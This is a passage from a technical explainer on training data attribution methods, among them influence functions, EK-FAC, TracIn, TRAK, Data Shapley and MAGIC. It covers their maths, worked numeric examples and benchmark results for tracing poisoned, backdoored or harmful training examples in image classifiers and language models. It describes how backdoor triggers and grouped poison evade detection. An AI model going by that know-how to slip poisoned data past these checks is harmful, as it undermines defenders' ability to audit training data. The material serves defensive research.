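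∇R(θ + Δ) + ε·∇L(z, θ + Δ) = 0

The original parameters were at a minimum of R, so ∇R(θ) = 0. After a small shift Δ, the gradient of R is about HΔ, where H is the Hessian. This is a square table of second derivatives, with one row and one column per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the slope along one parameter changes as another parameter moves. In the second term, ε is already small, so the gradient at θ is close enough. This leaves

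HΔ + ε·∇L(z, θ) ≈ 0, and therefore Δ ≈ −ε·H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The parameters then shift by about (1/n)·H⁻¹∇L(z, θ). Multiplying this shift by the slopes of the target's loss gives the influence function:

estimated effect of removing z on t = (1/n) · ∇L(t, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient of the training example z shows how much training on z would still change the parameters, and in which direction. If the model already fits z almost perfectly, this gradient and the score are both close to zero. The gradient of the target t shows which parameter changes would affect the target.

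The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. Removing z moves the parameters little in directions where the average loss rises steeply, but it can move them a long way in flat directions. Ordinary road sign pictures have no sticker, so they probably do little to constrain what a network learns about stickers.

Koh and Liang showed why the Hessian matters with a simple classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left the Hessian out, every training picture of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a particular test picture of a 7, and every 1 seemed to hurt. When they included it, many of the harmful pictures were 7s.

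The sign of the score differs between papers. Koh and Liang's score measures the effect of adding weight to a training example, so its formula has a minus sign and a helpful example gets a negative score. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its answer. A defender who mixes up the two conventions will delete the examples that counteract the poison and keep the poison.

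The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually satisfy neither condition, and H may have no usable inverse. Researchers add a small positive number, called damping, to the diagonal of H. This makes the calculation possible but changes the result.

### An example with four numbers

For example, a model might have one parameter, θ, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss on a number z is ½(θ − z)², so the best fit is the mean, 4. Removing the 10 lowers the mean to 2, so the leave-one-out effect of the 10 on the fit is −2.

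To get the influence estimate, take the slope of the loss on 10, which is θ − z = 4 − 10 = −6. The second derivative is 1 for every number, so H = 1. The estimated shift is

(1/4) · 1 · (−6) = −1.5

The estimate has the right sign but is a quarter too small, because the formula uses the curvature of the loss on all four numbers when only three remain after the removal. Dividing the estimate by 1 − 1/4 corrects this and gives exactly −2. With 50,000 numbers, the correction for removing one would be negligible.

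Adding a second 10 raises the mean to 5.2. Removing one copy brings it back to 4, a change of −1.2, and removing both brings it to 2, a change of −3.2. The two individual changes add up to only −2.4, because when one 10 is removed, the other still raises the mean. The influence function underestimates the changes even more, giving −0.96 for each copy and −1.92 for the pair.

For the same reason, leave-one-out misses poisoned examples that come in groups. Souly and colleagues' backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents and would presumably have worked about as well with 249. Leave-one-out would then score each document near zero, even though together they caused the backdoor.

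In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) poisoned the CIFAR-10 image dataset and trained classifiers on random subsets of it. They measured each classifier's confidence in the attacker's chosen label for one test image. Randomly removing up to half of the training data did not change this confidence, so no single image could have had much effect on a classifier trained on all the data.

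Adding up the scores of individual examples can still help compare groups. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that, in later work by Koh and others, summed influence scores underestimated the effect of removing a group of related examples but tended to rank the groups correctly.

### Self-influence

Without a known failure to explain, a defender can use each training example as its own target. Self-influence is the estimated effect of removing an example on the model's loss on that same example:

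self-influence of z = (1/n) · ∇L(z, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The self-influence of a training example z is high when the model would do badly on z without having trained on it. For example, a picture with a wrong label has high self-influence if no other picture supports that label. Koh and Liang used self-influence to decide which emails a human should check first in a spam dataset where they had flipped 10% of the labels. This found more of the flipped labels than checking the emails with the highest loss.

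For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the self-influence scores are 2.25, 1, 0.25 and 9, so the 10 stands out. Adding a second 10 lowers the score of each 10 to 4.6 and raises the score of the 1 to 3.5. Adding a third moves the mean to 6, so each 10 scores 2.7 and the 1 has the highest score, 4.2.

In that last case, half of the data is 10s, far more than the usual share of poison. But even if only 1% of the images in a dataset are poisoned, they may be the only ones with the trigger. A network can learn the trigger from the group and then fit each poisoned image easily, even if it didn't train on that one. Self-influence should therefore be better at finding isolated errors than a coordinated backdoor.

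### Approximating the curvature with EK-FAC

The other attribution methods estimate the same thing, what a training example contributed, but calculate it differently. They also differ in how many times the developer has to train a model. The counts in the table include the original training run.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out for each example | Trainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | The data and the training program | Change in the target's loss after removal | n + 1 |
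| Influence functions, including EK-FAC | Gradients and curvature of the finished model | Estimate of that change | 1 |
| TracIn | Gradients at several points during training | Estimated share of the fall in the target's loss | 1 |
| TRAK | Compressed gradients from several models | Estimated effect on the target output | A handful |
| Datamodels | Outputs of models trained on random subsets | A weight for predicting the target output | Often many thousands |
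| Data Shapley | The same kind of outputs, for subsets of all sizes | Average effect of adding the example | Up to 2ⁿ |
| Activation similarity | Activations of the finished model | Similarity to the target | 1 |

The main obstacle to using influence functions on a large network is the size of the Hessian, which would have 100 trillion entries for a network with ten million parameters. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by computing H⁻¹∇L(t, θ) iteratively, using only products of H with a vector. They do this once per target, then take the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient.

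EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the Hessian in a much smaller form. It ignores interactions between parameters in different layers. For each layer, it estimates the curvature from two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. It then measures the curvature again along directions set by the matrices' eigenvectors, which corrects part of the approximation error.

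A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have 280 trillion entries. The two small matrices have 34 million entries in total, and a computer can invert them easily.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first work to use EK-FAC for influence functions and to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters. The paper set the damping for each layer to a tenth of that layer's average curvature. It studied pretrained models, so the scores concern where a response came from in pretraining and don't explain why a finished assistant gave that response rather than another.

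A case study in *Usable XAI* (2024) shows the procedure for one piece of generated text. The researchers gave a fine-tuned model the first three sentences of a training document and used its continuation as the target. For each layer, they multiplied the target's gradient by the inverse curvature and stored the result. They then calculated the gradients of 100 candidate training documents, multiplied each by the stored result, and summed the products across layers to score each document. They checked whether the document that had supplied the opening sentences ranked near the top.

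The target can also be a whole pattern of behaviour. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) looked for the fine-tuning examples that made a model give harmful answers. They collected ten answers to each of 44 questions and had another model rate them. They then weighted each answer's gradient by how far its rating was above or below the average for that question, so harmful and harmless answers had opposite signs. Without this contrast, the scores might have picked out examples that taught the model to give advice at all, or to write in English.

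### TracIn follows the training run

Influence functions use only the finished model. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which measures each example's effect during training.

A training step on a single example z changes the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the step size, so the loss on the target t falls by about η∇L(t)·∇L(z). If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning from z also makes the target's answer more likely. In the ideal version of TracIn, the score of z is the total fall in the target's loss over all the steps that used z. The scores of all examples then add up to the fall in that loss over the whole of training.

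This ideal version would require the defender to know the target before training, and real programs process many examples in each step. The practical version therefore uses k checkpoints, which developers often save during training anyway:

TracIn(z, t) = η₁ · ∇L(t, θ₁)·∇L(z, θ₁) + … + ηₖ · ∇L(t, θₖ)·∇L(z, θₖ)

Computing this score doesn't require inverting a Hessian, and the model doesn't have to be fully trained or at a minimum of the loss. The drawback is that the score ignores how much a change in the model's parameters would raise the loss on the other training examples.

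TracIn also treats copies differently from leave-one-out, as the example with 1, 2, 3 and 10 illustrates. Suppose the target is 10 and training starts at θ = 0. Ignoring the step size, the products of each number's gradient with the target's are initially 10, 20, 30 and 100, because every number pulls the fit upwards. At the end of training, when θ = 4, the products are −18, −12, −6 and 36, because the smaller numbers now pull the fit away from the target.

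If there are two 10s, each still scores 100 at the start, the same as a single 10. At the end, where θ = 5.2, each scores only 23, compared with 36 for a single 10. The scores therefore depend heavily on which checkpoints are used. Garima and colleagues found that checkpoints where the loss was falling quickly were more informative than the same number of evenly spaced ones, because gradients become small late in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also cautions that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

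Garima and colleagues derived the formula for models trained with plain gradient descent. Most large models use optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step for each parameter, and Hammoudeh and Lowd note that a faithful version of the formula for such optimisers would be considerably more complicated.

Researchers often simplify TracIn further. Alongside EK-FAC, Paulo and colleagues used a version that takes gradients from only the last checkpoint and compares them by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the gradients, so examples with large gradients don't automatically get large scores. Renormalised influence is based on a similar idea.

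### TRAK turns the network into a simpler model

Statisticians have long had a good leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, apply this formula to a neural network by approximating the network as a logistic regression. Their method has five steps:

1. Replace the network's output with a straight-line approximation around the trained parameters. The output is the log odds of the right answer, log[p / (1 − p)]. Each example's gradient now serves as its list of inputs.
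2. Shorten every gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. This random projection approximately preserves the dot products between gradients, which are what the formula needs.
3. Calculate the score for each training example.
4. Repeat this for several models, each trained on a different random part of the data, and average the results.
5. Set small scores to zero and shrink the rest, on the assumption that only a few examples matter for any one target.

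If φ(z) is the shortened gradient of example z, Φ the matrix containing the shortened gradients of all the training examples, and p_z the probability that the model gives the correct label of z, the score in the third step is

φ(t)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) · (1 − p_z)

Like an influence function, the score combines a gradient for the target and a gradient for the training example, with an inverted matrix between them. If the projection shortens each gradient to 4,000 numbers, this matrix has only 4,000 rows and columns, however large the network is. The original formula for logistic regression also divides by a correction like the 1 − 1/4 that turned −1.5 into −2. Park and colleagues left this correction out because it made little difference in their tests.

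For a training example with a false label, p_z is the probability the network gives that label. A network that has learned a backdoor puts p_z near 1, so 1 − p_z is close to zero. Training on random subsets of the data may not help much, because each subset still contains many other poisoned examples with the same trigger. The gradient of a well-fitted example also shrinks, so influence functions have the same difficulty. This could be one reason *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that plain EK-FAC and TRAK scores often missed poisoned images.

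*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) proved that the straight-line approximation and the projection can both introduce large errors, so the exact order of the scores is unreliable. Examples with much larger effects than the rest still get much larger scores. The main theorems cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, but most modern networks have more. For finding poison, separating the influential examples from the rest matters more than their order, provided the poisoned examples have large individual effects.

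### Learning from many retrained models

Each leave-one-out retraining measures the effect of only one example. Feldman and Zhang proposed training models on random subsets, typically 70% of the data, and comparing the average loss on the target between models trained with and without each example, so that every model provides information about every example. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, Feldman and Zhang used 4,000 models for CIFAR-10, less than a tenth of the number leave-one-out would need.

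Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, fit a regression to results of this kind. They train many networks on random subsets and record the output of each one on the target. For classifiers, this output is the raw score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. They then look for weights that predict the output from a list of the examples that were in the subset:

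predicted output = w₀ + the sum of wᵢ over all examples i in the subset

The weight wᵢ is the attribution score of example i. A penalty on large weights sets many weights to zero. The regression uses only which examples were present, not their contents. The same networks can be reused for any number of targets, because only the recorded outputs and the regression change.

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. They used the resulting weights to choose small groups of training images that mattered for a particular prediction. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images was enough to make the networks misclassify the test image.

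Datamodels describe what a training procedure produces on average over its random choices. This is useful for judging whether a dataset is safe to train on. But an investigator usually wants to know why one particular model failed, and that model may differ from the average.

Subset size matters when the poison comes in groups. If a dataset contains 50 poisoned images, a random half contains about 25. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, half of the data was enough for the attack to work fully, so a regression on subsets of that size would have almost no variation to explain. The attacker's answer lost support only with smaller subsets, somewhere between 10% and 50% of the dataset. Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks on 10%, 20% and 75% of CIFAR-10 and found that the most useful size depended on the task.

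Data Shapley uses subsets of every size, so no single size has to be chosen. In 2019, Ghorbani and Zou applied the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members, to training data. For each subset size, the method takes the average change in the result from adding z to a random subset of that size. The Shapley value of z is the average of these changes over all sizes.

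In the example with the numbers 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10, suppose the fit is 0 before the model sees any data. Adding one of the 10s to subsets containing zero, one, two, three and four of the other numbers raises the fit by 10, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 on average. The Shapley value of that 10 is the average of these five changes, 3.54. The last change, 1.2, is the leave-one-out effect. With only one 10 in the data, the Shapley value would be 4.67 and the leave-one-out effect 2. The second copy reduces the Shapley value by 24% and the leave-one-out effect by 40%. The Shapley value falls less because many of the subsets don't contain the other copy.

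The Shapley values of all the examples add up to the difference between the result with all the data and the result with none, and two examples that always have the same effect get the same value.

An exact calculation may require training a model on every possible subset of the n training examples, or 2ⁿ models. Ghorbani and Zou's sampling method adds the examples one by one in random order and trains a model after each addition. They estimate that it needs about n such orderings, so 50,000 examples would require about 2.5 billion trainings. They also proposed a faster version that takes only one gradient step per model but is usually somewhat less accurate.

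Lin and colleagues cut the number of trainings much further by assuming that only a few examples matter for a given target. This assumption suits data poisoning, where the harmful examples are usually a small part of the dataset. They include each example with a probability that varies from subset to subset, then estimate all the effects in one regression. If the probability is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the result is the Shapley value. If only k of the n examples have an effect, the number of trainings grows in proportion to k log n. With 50 influential examples among 50,000, k log n is about 540, though the theory doesn't determine the constant that multiplies it.

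### Scores from activations

The methods that use the least compute compare activations. The defender runs the target and every training example through the trained model, records the activations of one layer, and ranks the training examples by how similar their activations are to the target's. This needs no gradients or further training.

Such a score can directly reveal some kinds of poisoned data, such as the altered dog pictures whose activations resemble those of a particular bird.

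However, a training image can closely resemble the target without having changed the model's answer. The similarity score also doesn't depend on the example's label unless the defender adds it. Koh and Liang found that some of the training images that most helped a network recognise a fish were pictures of dogs, which the network represented very differently from the fish. In Park and colleagues' tests, activation similarity was of little use for predicting how a model's output would change after training on different data.

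Some methods combine activations with information about the training examples' labels. Representer points, which Hammoudeh and Lowd also describe, multiply the similarity between the final-layer activations of a training example and the target by a number that reflects how badly the model fits the training example. In theory, these products add up to the model's output on the target, but only if the last layer has fully converged, so the defender may have to train that layer further first.

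A defender can also replace the network with a nearest-neighbour classifier that works on the network's activations. A formula gives this classifier's exact Shapley values once the training examples are sorted by distance from the target. This avoids all the retraining, but the values describe the substitute classifier and may not hold for the network.

In language models, attribution methods can also compare a training example with a direction in the activations that represents a trait such as harmfulness, as with probe vectors and Concept Influence.

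All these scores depend on the choice of layer. Many methods use the last layer because it is small and close to the output. But Hammoudeh and Lowd found in earlier work that some attacks were clearly visible in a network's last layer and others only in its first, even with the same type of network and the same dataset. A defender who checks only the last layer could therefore miss an attack that is clearly visible in another.

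## How accurate the scores are and what they cost on large models

An attribution score predicts how a model would behave if it were trained on different data. The only direct way to check a score is to retrain the model on the changed data and compare its behavior with the prediction. Researchers can do this hundreds of times with a small network, but even one retraining of a large language model may cost too much.

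### Testing scores by retraining

The most common test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate it as follows:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same share, such as 1%.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on the target.
3. Predict each of these losses by adding up the scores of the missing examples.
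4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual losses, which compares their rank order, and average it over many targets.

A perfect ranking gives an LDS of 1, and guessing gives about 0. The score ignores the size of the predicted changes. For example, a model that fits the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with their mean gives 4. The influence function estimates that removing the 1 would shift the mean by 0.75 and removing the 2 would shift it by 0.5, a total of 1.25. Removing both moves the mean to 6.5, a shift of 2.5. The estimate is exactly half the true shift for all six possible pairs, but the six estimates are in the right order, so their rank correlation with the true shifts is 1.

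Another test is to remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain, and compare the result with that of removing the same number at random. Paulo and colleagues did this with a model fine-tuned on bad career advice, using 12 random seeds for each version of the data. The model fine-tuned on all the data gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, and removing a random 20% of the data barely changed that rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%.

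The two tests can disagree because the LDS depends on the scores of all examples, while the removal test depends only on those at the top. Suppose 500 of 50,000 training images contain a backdoor trigger. Removing a random 1% of the data takes out about five of them, and the other 495 keep the backdoor working. The differences between the retrained models then come almost entirely from clean images and chance. A method could therefore get a high LDS without finding the poison, or a low one despite ranking all 500 poisoned images at the top, which makes the removal test closer to what a defender needs.

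Being good at recognising bad examples also doesn't necessarily make a method good at finding the ones that most affect the model. When Paulo and colleagues mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice, WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text, identified the bad advice with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC, but filtering by EK-FAC scores worked better.

### The dispute over influence functions

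In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence scores with the results of retraining. They began with a tiny network because they could calculate its Hessian exactly, and trained it on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. The scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the effects of removing single examples when the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 when it was trained without it. Widening the network's layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also made the scores much less accurate.

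On Iris, the usual approximation of the inverse Hessian was only slightly worse than the exact one, so it was not the main source of error. Basu and colleagues attributed part of the error to the loss curving more sharply in deeper networks, which makes it riskier to extrapolate from a tiny change in an example's weight to removing the example completely. Accuracy also varied a lot with the choice of target. On ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs, even the leave-one-out effects used as the reference were noisy.

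Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the scores are fairly accurate estimates of something other than leave-one-out retraining. They divided the mismatch into five parts:

- **Warm-start gap:** Influence functions describe small changes around the trained parameters. Retraining from random parameters can end at a quite different solution.
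- **Proximity gap:** Damping, the small number added to the Hessian's diagonal, has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the original parameters.
- **Non-convergence gap:** Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so retraining to the minimum also includes the effect of training for longer.
- **Linearisation error:** The formula extrapolates in a straight line.
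- **Solver error:** The calculation of the inverse Hessian is approximate.

The first three accounted for most of the mismatch. In most networks, the last two were at least ten times smaller.

The four numbers can illustrate the non-convergence gap. If training had stopped at 3 instead of 4, retraining to the minimum without the 1 would give 5, an increase of 2. Finishing the original training would have raised the result by 1 anyway, so removing the 1 accounts for only half of the increase.

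Bae and colleagues call the quantity that influence functions do estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To find the PBRF for removing example z, start from the trained parameters θ₀ and look for the θ that minimises

(1/n) · [D₁(θ) + … + Dₙ(θ)] − (1/n) · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here Dᵢ measures how far the model's output on training example i has moved from its original value. If u is the new output, v is the old one and ℓ is the loss as a function of the output, then D = ℓ(u) − ℓ(v) − ∇ℓ(v)·(u − v). For a squared-error loss, ½(output − label)², D is half the squared distance between the two outputs. The middle term of the objective favours a higher loss on z. The last term, where λ is the damping, keeps the parameters close to their original values. The solution is roughly a model that has unlearned z while changing its other outputs as little as possible.

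In Bae and colleagues' tests, influence scores closely matched the PBRF on a wide variety of tasks, even where they failed to predict retraining. But this does not explain all of the earlier results. Basu and colleagues started their retraining on Iris from the trained parameters, so there was no warm-start gap. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) still considered the reason for the fragility unclear.

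The PBRF has nonetheless become a common reference. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it instead of retraining to judge influence estimates for groups of examples. Its answer is local, which can help an investigator find the examples that support a mistake in the current model. But it doesn't predict how a new model will behave if a developer deletes the suspect examples and trains again from scratch.

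### How much depends on the random seed

A random seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the examples, and no attribution method can predict its effect from the data. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore split the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

average error = (prediction − average output)² + variance of the output across seeds

A better attribution method can reduce the error in predicting the average output, but not the variation caused by the random seed. If the seed causes as much variation in the output as the choice of training subset does, even a perfect prediction of the average output has a correlation of only √(1/2), or about 0.71, with the results of single training runs. If the seed causes nine times as much variation, the limit is √(1/10), or about 0.32. A low LDS can therefore result from noisy retraining as well as from poor attribution scores.

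Researchers can average over seeds, but the noise is an especially large problem for single examples, whose effects are small. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of removing 50 examples, one at a time, from a set of 1,024, and repeated each comparison with 50 pairs of seeds. The correlation between measured effects and attribution scores was still only 0.40 for their own method and 0.36 for the earlier method LoGRA.

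### Following every training step with MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this noise by attributing one training run. They fix the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice, so that only the examples' weights can change the result. Their method, MAGIC, calculates the exact rate at which the final output changes with each weight.

It does this by working backwards through training from the gradient of the target's loss for the finished model. At each step, it loads the saved state and the batch of examples, calculates how the weight on each example affected that loss, and passes the remaining sensitivity back to the step before. An example's score is the sum of its contributions over the run. Unlike this method, TracIn doesn't account for how later steps strengthen or undo a contribution.

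When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a small language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it reached 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes caused by removing data almost exactly.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, confirmed the gap between methods with 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters:

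| Method | What it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of training, with gradients and curvature held constant in each | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC needs a repeatable training run, and outsiders usually can't repeat the pretraining of a published model. The run must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight does not cause erratic changes in the result. Many standard training programs aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps first and treating the resulting model as the starting point often fixes this, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to data from those early steps.

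For each target, MAGIC needs three to five times as much computation as training the model. On CIFAR-10, this took 15 minutes on one A100 graphics card, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. However, MAGIC's computation grows in proportion to the number of targets, while theirs hardly grows. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce MAGIC's computation by running the backward pass on weighted combinations of targets and estimating the individual scores from the results. They tested this on a small image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

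Someone investigating a backdoor may not need separate scores for each triggered prompt, because the average loss over a set of them can serve as a single target. The bigger problem is that MAGIC assumes the effect of removing several examples together equals the sum of their individual effects. Its LDS fell as the share of randomly removed data rose from 1% to 20%. MAGIC can therefore miss poisoned examples that come in groups, just as leave-one-out can.

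Faster methods can sometimes come close to MAGIC's accuracy. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested AdamW-influence, which accounts for the optimiser's adjustments, on GPT-2. Its scores had a correlation of 0.845 with the effects of removing single passages, compared with 0.833 for MAGIC, and took less time to compute. But the model had trained on only 512 short passages in 16 steps, so this doesn't show that the method would work as well over a long run.

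### Cheap baselines on language models

Most tests on larger language models use retrieval instead of retraining. Researchers hide examples of a known kind in the training data and check whether a method ranks them at the top.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models with about seven billion parameters each, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole model. In one test, they mixed 20 harmful examples with 230 harmless ones and tested whether each method could trace the fine-tuned model's harmful answers to the harmful examples. On Llama-2, similarity between activations ranked a harmful example first in 98% of cases, compared with at most 7% for three gradient methods.

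Finding all the harmful examples was harder. On Llama-2, 51% of the 20 examples that activation similarity ranked highest were correct, compared with 13% to 14% for the gradient methods. On Mistral, only 16% of activation similarity's top 20 were correct.

Activation similarity was also much more accurate than the gradient methods on backdoors. With one trigger in the data, the gradient methods ranked an example with that trigger first in 72% to 82% of cases. With five different triggers, they did so in only 16% to 43% of cases, while activation similarity stayed at 96% or above.

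Li and colleagues offer three explanations. First, damping can overwhelm the Hessian and make its inverse almost the same in every direction, which reduces the calculation to comparing gradients. Second, it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. Third, they argue that the size of a parameter change is a poor guide to behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless and on harmful data moved Llama-2's parameters equally far, but the rate of harmful answers was 0.5% after the harmless data and 91% after the harmful data.

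The last argument is weak, because an influence score depends on the direction of the parameter change as well as its size. The LoRIF experiments on GPT-2 are evidence against the first argument as a general explanation. LoGRA had an LDS of 0.31 and plain gradient comparison only 0.06, with gradients compressed to the same size. The main difference was that LoGRA also used the curvature, which evidently mattered in those experiments.

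In the same experiments, activation similarity did best at retrieving harmful examples, but its LDS was 0.01, which made it nearly useless for predicting the effects of random removals. Li and colleagues had assumed that the most influential examples are of the same kind as the target, and those are the examples activation similarity picks out. It may work well for a defender who wants to find more examples like a known bad one, though it doesn't show that those examples caused the behaviour.

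*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares such methods on three practical tasks. One is to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. A harder version adds examples in which the assistant refuses a harmful request, so the prompts look unsafe but the answers are not. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision at different levels of recall. Random guessing would score below 0.01.

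In the second task, the methods search for the training text behind a stated fact. Jiao and colleagues replaced some names in this text with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that matching words would no longer be enough to find it. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. LESS compares compressed gradients, adjusted for the optimiser. BM25 is a standard keyword search.

| | Unsafe examples | Unsafe examples with refusals added | Facts (recall in top 50) |
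|---|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity | 0.99 | 0.59 | 63% |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.57 | 0.44 | 63% |
| LESS | 0.63 | 0.37 | 49% |
| WildGuard | 0.83 | 0.82 | – |
| BM25 | – | – | 31% |

All the similarity methods did much worse when the data included refusals, because they misclassified the refusals as unsafe examples. WildGuard's performance hardly changed. Gradients did have an advantage on a smaller model, Pythia-1B, where the gradient-based method LESS found 50% of the relevant texts, compared with 38% for activation similarity and 31% for BM25.

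The third task is to choose training data that will improve a model. For a pretrained model with a billion parameters, gradient similarity raised the average benchmark score from 46.7% to 47.6%. BM25 raised it to 47.5%, and gradient similarity needed 11 times as much computation. A simple classifier of educational value did slightly better than both. Methods that need less computation are therefore worth trying first, but a harm classifier can't detect a clean-label poison, and a keyword search only helps if the poison shares words with the target.

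### Storing millions of gradients

For a model with seven billion parameters, one example's gradient takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and the gradients for a million examples would take up 14 petabytes. A developer must either recompute the gradients for each new batch of targets or store them in compressed form.

LoGRA compresses the gradient of each layer from both sides. If a layer has I inputs and O outputs, its gradient G is a table with O rows and I columns. LoGRA multiplies it by two small random matrices:

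compressed gradient = P_outᵀ · G · P_in

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, reducing each side by a factor of 128 shrinks the gradient from 16.8 million numbers to a 32 by 32 table of 1,024. TRAK would instead need one very large random matrix to project the whole gradient at once.

Stronger compression makes the scores less accurate. LoRIF therefore uses larger tables but stores each one as the product of a column and a row, because most of the information in a gradient lies along a few directions. A 256 by 256 table then takes 512 numbers, half as many as LoGRA's 32 by 32 table. LoRIF also keeps only the main directions of the curvature matrix, which would otherwise grow with the square of the table's size.

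For larger models, LoRIF uses the tail-patch score, which measures how much the probability of the target rises after the model trains for one extra step on the highest-ranked examples. This takes much less compute than retraining, but it tests the effect of training on examples again rather than removing them. The times below are for scoring a batch of 487 targets on GPT-2 and 1,000 on the larger models.

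| Model | Method | Accuracy | Storage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | EK-FAC | LDS 0.39 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |
| GPT-2 | LoGRA | LDS 0.31 | 575 GiB | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-2 | LoRIF | LDS 0.34 | 511 GiB | 4.8 minutes |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGRA | Tail-patch 0.55% | 1,639 GiB | 13 minutes |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF | Tail-patch 0.99% | 647 GiB | 8 minutes |
| Apertus-70B | LoGRA | Tail-patch 0.18% | 1,815 GiB | 18 minutes |
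| Apertus-70B | LoRIF | Tail-patch 0.39% | 1,335 GiB | 14 minutes |

EK-FAC was the most accurate method on GPT-2, but it stores only the curvature, so it has to recompute every training gradient. Recomputing them may be acceptable for one investigation, but not for a developer who wants to trace new failures every day.

Bergson, an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI, can either store gradients for later searches or score each training example as it goes and keep only the scores. On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, it handled models with up to 72 billion parameters using plain gradient comparison, and up to 14 billion using EK-FAC.

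Quirke and colleagues also used Bergson to apply MAGIC to a model with seven billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA on 130 million tokens of mostly biology-related text. They removed the 10% of tokens that contributed most to the model's biosecurity knowledge and retrained it. Its loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed random tokens instead.

### Attribution at pretraining scale

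Researchers have applied attribution to very large models, but usually with far less data than pretraining uses. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* extended influence functions from models with 300 million parameters to one with 52 billion. Liu and colleagues used their dattri-LLM library to run EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters using four H200 cards, but the speed test covered only 512 passages, about 260,000 tokens. They used retraining to check accuracy only on models with up to seven billion parameters.

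The LoRIF team scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for Apertus-70B. TrackStar's developers reported in 2024 that they had searched more than 160 billion tokens of pretraining text for an eight-billion-parameter model.

Searching 100 million documents would take about 38 terabytes of storage at the roughly 380 kilobytes per example that LoRIF used for Apertus-70B, which would not by itself rule out the search. Computing every document's gradient once is a bigger obstacle. It takes about as much compute as training on the whole collection once, and developers often pretrain for only one or a few passes. A smaller model would need less compute, but Paulo and colleagues found that scores transfer only partly between models.

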